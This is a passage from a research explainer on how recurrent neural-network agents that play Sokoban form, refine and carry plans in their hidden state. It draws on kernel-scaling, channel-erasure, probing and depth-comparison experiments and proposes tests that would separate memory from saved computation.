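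Stronger kernels should therefore help where extra ticks do not. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the factor in this example from 0.8 to 0.96, and the path reaches 56 squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the trained network's recurrent kernels by 1.2, without further training, it solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25.

A factor of 1.4 was too large on a 40×40 level. In the example above, it would make each square stronger than the last (0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12), so even a wrong path would sustain itself. In the network, part of the state settled on a wrong plan, which was stuck in a loop and could not backtrack, while activations elsewhere on the board kept changing rapidly and apparently at random.

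### Refinement, search or convergence?

There is strong evidence that extra ticks refine the plan. Each tick starts from the unfinished plan the previous tick left, and on average the plan becomes longer and predicts the agent's behavior better. But a single tick may make the plan worse, because a path can grow toward a wall before it shrinks again.

Whether the agent searches depends partly on how search is defined. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined it as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't do this. They could not find a separate value for each plan in the hidden state, and the number of thinking steps a level required was not clearly related to the number of positions examined by A\*, a standard search algorithm. They acknowledged that the agent might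 search with a different heuristic from the one they gave A\*.

Bush and colleagues describe the same kind of agent as searching forward from boxes and backward from targets in parallel. In their examples, the agent abandons a route that turns out to be impossible, or finds a new target for one of two boxes it had planned to push to the same place. These examples come from handcrafted levels and show that the agent can make such changes, but not how often it does.

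The later work on path channels supports part of this description. The network holds rival paths at the same time, extends them, removes blocked ones and selects one. But it does not seem to compare the rewards they would bring, and short routes usually win only because they connect first. In one test, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes in its state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route because that route's activation was stronger when it connected.

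Taufeeque and colleagues now compare a path's activation to a value, and describe the agent as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. The comparison is reasonable for blocked paths, where low activation marks a bad option. It is weaker for choosing between two workable paths, because activation there seems to measure how well a path has connected, not how much reward it would earn. The agent can fairly be said to search, since it explores and eliminates routes, but there is little evidence that it chooses between them by predicted reward.

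These experiments provide only indirect evidence about convergence. They tracked success rates, decoded plans and individual channels, but not how much the whole state changed from one step to the next, so they do not establish whether a DRC agent reaches a fixed point on an unchanging board. Long runs from varied starting states, like those used with maze networks, would test this directly.

Some of the agent's behavior resembles settling into an attractor. On a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues forced a roundabout plan on the agent for four steps, and it returned to a simpler route when they stopped. But on a level with two equally good paths, an edit at the first step was enough to fix its choice permanently. Without the edit, it walked three steps along one path, turned round and took the other.

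Other observations suggest that a plan does not always stay settled. Bush and colleagues showed the agent boards without a player, where nothing can move. The agent still formed plans to connect boxes and targets, but on some boards the plan disappeared after many steps. The agent had never seen such boards in training, so this may not happen in normal play. But the level that it solved with 16 thinking steps and not with 32 is an ordinary puzzle, so the extra ticks must have changed something that affected the outcome there too.

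The agent's plan can also depend on what the board looked like earlier. When Bush and colleagues removed a wall and opened a shorter route for a box, the agent switched to it on some levels but kept the old route on others. The old plan could not have affected the result if the network were path independent and had run long enough to settle on a fixed point. They showed only the first six steps, though, and those 18 ticks may have been too few for the old plan to fade.

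## Interventions on agents: is the carried state memory or saved computation?

An agent that keeps following an outdated route after a wall disappears must still hold something in its state from before the change. Researchers can test how much an agent relies on the state it carries over by erasing part of that state and counting the levels the agent still solves.

### Erasing the plan

In their 2025 study of path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased selected channels of a DRC(3,3). They set each channel's value from earlier steps to zero and recomputed it from the previous observation alone. The channel could still receive information from the board and from untouched channels, but it could no longer store a plan over several steps. Recomputing the value also kept it closer to the values that occurred in training than zero would be.

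They did this with three groups of channels on medium-difficulty levels:

| Channels erased | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| **All 59 path channels** | 57.6% ± 2.8 |
| **37 path channels chosen at random** | 41.3% ± 2.4 |
| **All 37 other channels** | 10.5% ± 1.9 |

Erasing path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing the same number of other channels, so the greater damage is not due only to the path group being larger (59 channels against 37).

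The contents of the channels suggest that erasing the path channels did the most damage because they take the longest to refill. A path across the board takes many ticks to build. Of the 37 other channels, eight mostly mark targets, boxes or the player, which the network can read off the board again almost at once. Another eight hold the next move, which the network derives from the path channels. The remaining 21 have no clear interpretation.

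The trained network needs its carried plan to play well, but this doesn't prove that its choices depend on its history. Suppose every way of reaching a given board left the same plan in the state. Erasing the plan would still ruin the agent's play, but in normal play its moves would depend only on the current board, so it would have no memory by the behavioural definition. Ruling this out requires comparing two histories that lead to the same board and that the agent could really have had.

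### Why the loss is so large

The current board contains everything the agent needs to choose well, so the agent probably loses so much because it has too little time to compute. Suppose a box has to travel 20 squares, and each tick extends the plan by one square from the box and one from the target, so that the two parts meet after ten ticks. With three ticks per environment step, an intact agent completes the route during its fourth step and can then keep it.

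An agent whose path channels go back to zero in this way can build on at most six ticks, three on the previous board and three on the current one, which cover 12 of the 20 squares. After 40 steps the agent has run 120 ticks, but the middle of the route is still missing because the work from earlier steps doesn't accumulate.

Small error rates also add up in a game with irreversible moves. If a level has ten pushes that could ruin it, an agent that gets each one right with probability 0.99 survives them all about 90% of the time. At 0.9 per push, it survives about 35% of the time.

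The choice of levels probably also makes the loss larger than it would be on ordinary levels. The experiment used medium levels, all of which the stateless DRC(1,1) of Guez and colleagues had already failed to solve.

Some of the damage may also arise because the untouched channels still reflect the old plan, which leaves the network with a combination of values that may never have occurred in training. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues suspected a similar problem when they edited the plan at one square and left contradictory information at the others.

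### Resetting an agent and training one without a state

A trained DRC learned its weights with a carried state, so removing that state tests what that particular network relies on. An agent trained without a carried state from the start could learn to play without one, so training such an agent is the way to find out what the game requires.

The two experiments give very different results. The DRC(3,3) from the erasure experiment normally solves about 77% of the medium validation levels. With its state erased, it solves about 19% if the fall of 57.6% is in percentage points, or about 32% if the fall is a proportion of the original rate. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a residual network, which carries no state, for the same two billion steps, and it solves 59% of these levels. It has more than twice as many parameters as the DRC, but its score shows that many of the medium levels don't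 require a carried state, even though the DRC depends on one.

Ordinary levels require even less, since Guez and colleagues found that their stateless DRC(1,1) solved around 95% of them. They reset the network's state during training too, so it learned to play without carried state.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* compares agents trained with and without a carried state more systematically. All its agents make a single pass through their layers at each environment step, so they can continue a computation only by carrying it to the next step. A layer may contain several ConvLSTM modules side by side, which let the researchers vary the number of layers while keeping computation per step roughly equal, by making deeper networks narrower.

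After 50 million training steps, the agents had these solve rates on 1,000 ordinary test levels:

| Layers | Small budget, with state | Small budget, without | Large budget, with state | Large budget, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 86.0% | 3.2% | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| **2** | 91.9% | 30.5% | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| **4** | 92.7% | 59.6% | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| **8** | 86.1% | 74.6% | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| **16** | 79.0% | 73.2% | 88.6% | 93.0% |

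Agents with a carried state peaked at two to four layers, while stateless ones needed more layers. Stateless agents with one layer had plenty of computation, but almost none of it was sequential, and a bigger budget only raised them from 3.2% to 4.6%.

At the large budget, the advantage of a carried state shrinks from about 92 percentage points with one layer to 46, 20 and 4 points with two, four and eight layers. With 16 layers, the stateless agents do better. This is the strongest evidence that the state mainly saves computation. If the state held facts that the board doesn't show, adding layers could not replace it.

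Two details complicate the evidence. The advantage of carrying a state disappears at 16 layers partly because the agents that carry one get worse, and the paper suggests that deep recurrent updates may be hard to train. The best agent with a state is also still 5.7 points ahead of the best agent without one. Longer training might close most of that gap, since the residual network from 2024 solved 97.9% of the same test levels after two billion steps.

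It is also surprising that one stateless layer solves under 5% of ordinary levels here and about 95% in Guez and colleagues' work. The output stages may explain part of the difference. Guez and colleagues pass every position of the grid to a fully connected layer, which can relate distant squares in one operation, while the newer agents first pool the positions into summaries of the whole board. Guez and colleagues also usually trained their agents for much longer, often for a billion steps or more. The table therefore shows the size of the advantage for one design and training length, not the value of a carried state in Sokoban generally.

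### A plan that grows from step to step

If agents use the carried state to continue a computation, a shallow agent should start an episode with a less complete plan than a deep one and catch up later. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* tested this by training probes on four agents that carried a state and had one, two, four and eight layers. The probes predicted each agent's future movements on 906 levels that all four agents solved. The researchers set the probes' thresholds so that about 93% of the predictions were correct for each agent, then measured what share of the actual movements the probes found.

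The two-layer agent caught up with the four-layer agent within a few environment steps. The one-layer agent also gained on the eight-layer agent but never fully caught up.

This could also happen because fewer moves remain as an episode goes on, which might make any agent's plan easier to complete. The residual network of Taufeeque and colleagues provides a rough check, because it has to compute its plan again on every board. Its decoded plans did not improve over the environment steps. The network and the probe were different, but the result suggests that having fewer moves left doesn't automatically produce better plans.

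Agents with one tick per step offer a cleaner test, because if their plans improve while the board stays the same, the improvement must come through the carried state. Bush and colleagues gave a DRC(9,1) five thinking steps and found that its decoded plan became more accurate with each one. The thinking steps also let it solve an additional 5.3% of medium levels. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same improvement in the plans of a DRC(1,1). These agents carry unfinished plans from one step to the next and build on them.

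### Plans in agents without a carried state

A long plan in the hidden state does not by itself show that an agent remembers anything. In the non-recurrent residual network of Taufeeque and colleagues, a probe for future box pushes reached an F1 of 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for a similar probe on their DRC(3,3), although they tested the two on different sets of levels. The residual network's probe could predict pushes 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. Probes trained on single layers reached an F1 of at most 63.9%, so the layers may hold different parts of the plan.

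The residual network, like the DRC, has a plan. The other main findings about the DRC did not carry over, because they concerned what the agent does with extra time. A network without a state gives the same output whenever it sees the same board, so it can't benefit from thinking steps or from walking in circles.

Bush and colleagues found preliminary evidence that the plan in their residual network affects its behaviour. They used probe weights to push the network toward a longer route, as they had with the DRC, but had to make the edits four times as strong. Edits to the first layer worked very well, even though probes read the plan more accurately from later layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may form a rough plan in the first layer and refine it afterwards, which would make the plan easiest to change at the start.

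An agent can therefore plan 50 steps ahead, discard the plan after one move and recompute it from the next board.

### Two readings of the carried state

The argument for calling the state saved computation is that extra layers can replace it. Agents with enough layers play well without a carried state, and agents with fewer layers use it to finish plans that a deeper network would complete in a single step. Agents also tend to abandon a plan when a better one is available. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a worse plan on their DRC, it usually found and followed a better one.

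But one can argue that keeping a plan is a form of memory. Someone who works out a route on a map and then walks it without looking again is remembering the route, even with the map still in their pocket. Under the behavioural definition, a plan also counts as memory whenever different histories produce different plans and those plans lead to different choices.

The state may also store a choice that can't be read from the board. The best example is the level with two equally good paths, where the agent of Taufeeque and colleagues turned round after three steps unless an edit had fixed its choice. If its first three steps were the same with and without the edit, then the boards, the player's position and the number of ticks all matched when the unedited agent turned round. Only the carried state would then have differed, so computation on the board alone could not have shown which agent was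 about to turn back.

This result comes from one handcrafted level, and the researchers introduced the commitment themselves. It shows that the state can hold a choice that affects later moves, but not how often this happens in ordinary play.

Sokoban doesn't require such commitments. A memoryless policy could follow a fixed rule, such as going left whenever two paths are equally good. But an agent with only a few ticks per step might slightly prefer the left path from one square and the right path from the next, and so walk back and forth. Sticking to an earlier choice would prevent this. When the unedited agent changed its choice, it took six extra steps and lost 0.6 points in this version of the game.

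The outdated route in Bush and colleagues' wall experiment fits the descriptions of both saved computation and memory. It is like a saved result that a program keeps using after the data have changed. But the route also reflects something the agent can no longer see, which is that a wall used to stand in the way.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether saved results should be called "memory". The rest is a factual question about whether an agent that lost its state and had time to think would play as well as before and make the same choices. The comparisons across depths suggest that it could learn to play about as well. There is much less evidence about whether it would make the same choices.

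### Tests that could separate the two

Four tests would help, and researchers have already run parts of them. The table gives the clearest result one could expect under each reading:

| Test | If the state only saves computation | If it also stores a choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Reset the state, then add ticks** | Both the success rate and the moves recover | The success rate recovers, but some moves change |
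| **Change the past and keep the board fixed** | Differences fade with extra ticks | Some differences remain |
| **Swap states between runs on the same board** | Both runs arrive at the same plan | Each run takes over the other's choice |
| **Unroll the agent and hide older boards** | The moves stay the same | Moves may change once the board on which the agent made its choice is hidden |

**Reset, then extra thinking steps.** One could stop an agent at its tenth step, reset its whole state to the initial value and give it ten thinking steps before it moves. An intact copy should get the same ten steps, because thinking steps can raise the success rate by themselves. The erasure experiment covers the reset, but its agent had to keep playing without time to recover. The usual thinking-step experiments add the extra steps at the start of an episode, when the agent has no plan to lose.

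A complete reset also avoids the conflict between erased and untouched channels. If the agent failed to recover, it might be because it had never learned to start from a half-finished board. Training it on some of these boards and repeating the test would show whether this was the problem.

The pacing experiment of Taufeeque and colleagues comes close to this test. When they replaced the agent's circular walk with thinking steps, it reached the same board after the same number of ticks, but after seeing different boards along the way. In most levels, its moves then matched those of the original run for at least 30 steps, the length of the median solution to an ordinary training level. The exact boards it had just seen therefore often made no difference to its moves.

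In the other levels the moves diverged sooner. But the published comparison tracks only the moves, not their probabilities, so a tiny difference could have tipped the choice between two almost equally likely moves. Walking in a circle also changes the past only slightly, because no box moves. A tougher test would have the agent push the same boxes in a different order and finish with the player on the same square after the same number of ticks.

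Bansal and colleagues replaced the state of maze-solving networks with the state from a different maze, and the networks recovered and solved the maze in their input. Giving a Sokoban agent the state from an unrelated level would similarly show how quickly the current board overrides a wrong plan.

Swapping states between two runs on the same board would reveal more about commitments. On the level with two equal paths, one copy of the agent might be heading left and the other right. If researchers swapped the copies' states while both saw the same board, and each copy then took the other's path, the state must have determined the choice. Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues made similar edits, but they changed only some squares of the plan. A swap would replace the whole state with one the agent had produced itself, so its parts would at least be consistent with each other.

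**The unrolled agent.** For a DRC(3,3) at its twentieth step, the unrolled network has 60 copies of the update and receives 20 boards, each for three ticks. It gives exactly the same output as the agent. The test keeps all 60 copies but controls which boards they receive. For example, one could keep the last five boards and give the earlier copies the oldest of those five instead of their original boards. This would reduce the information about the past without changing the number of ticks.

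If only the current board remains, this is the same as resetting the state and running 60 ticks. One could then add older boards one at a time until the original action probabilities return, to estimate how far back the agent's behaviour depends on what it saw. Erasing the path channels partly resembles this test, because it limited those channels to recent boards, but it also removed most of their computing time.

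Residual networks and the memoryless Looped Actor can't replace this test, because they were trained separately and had to learn to play without memory of earlier steps. The unrolled network keeps the weights of the agent being tested.
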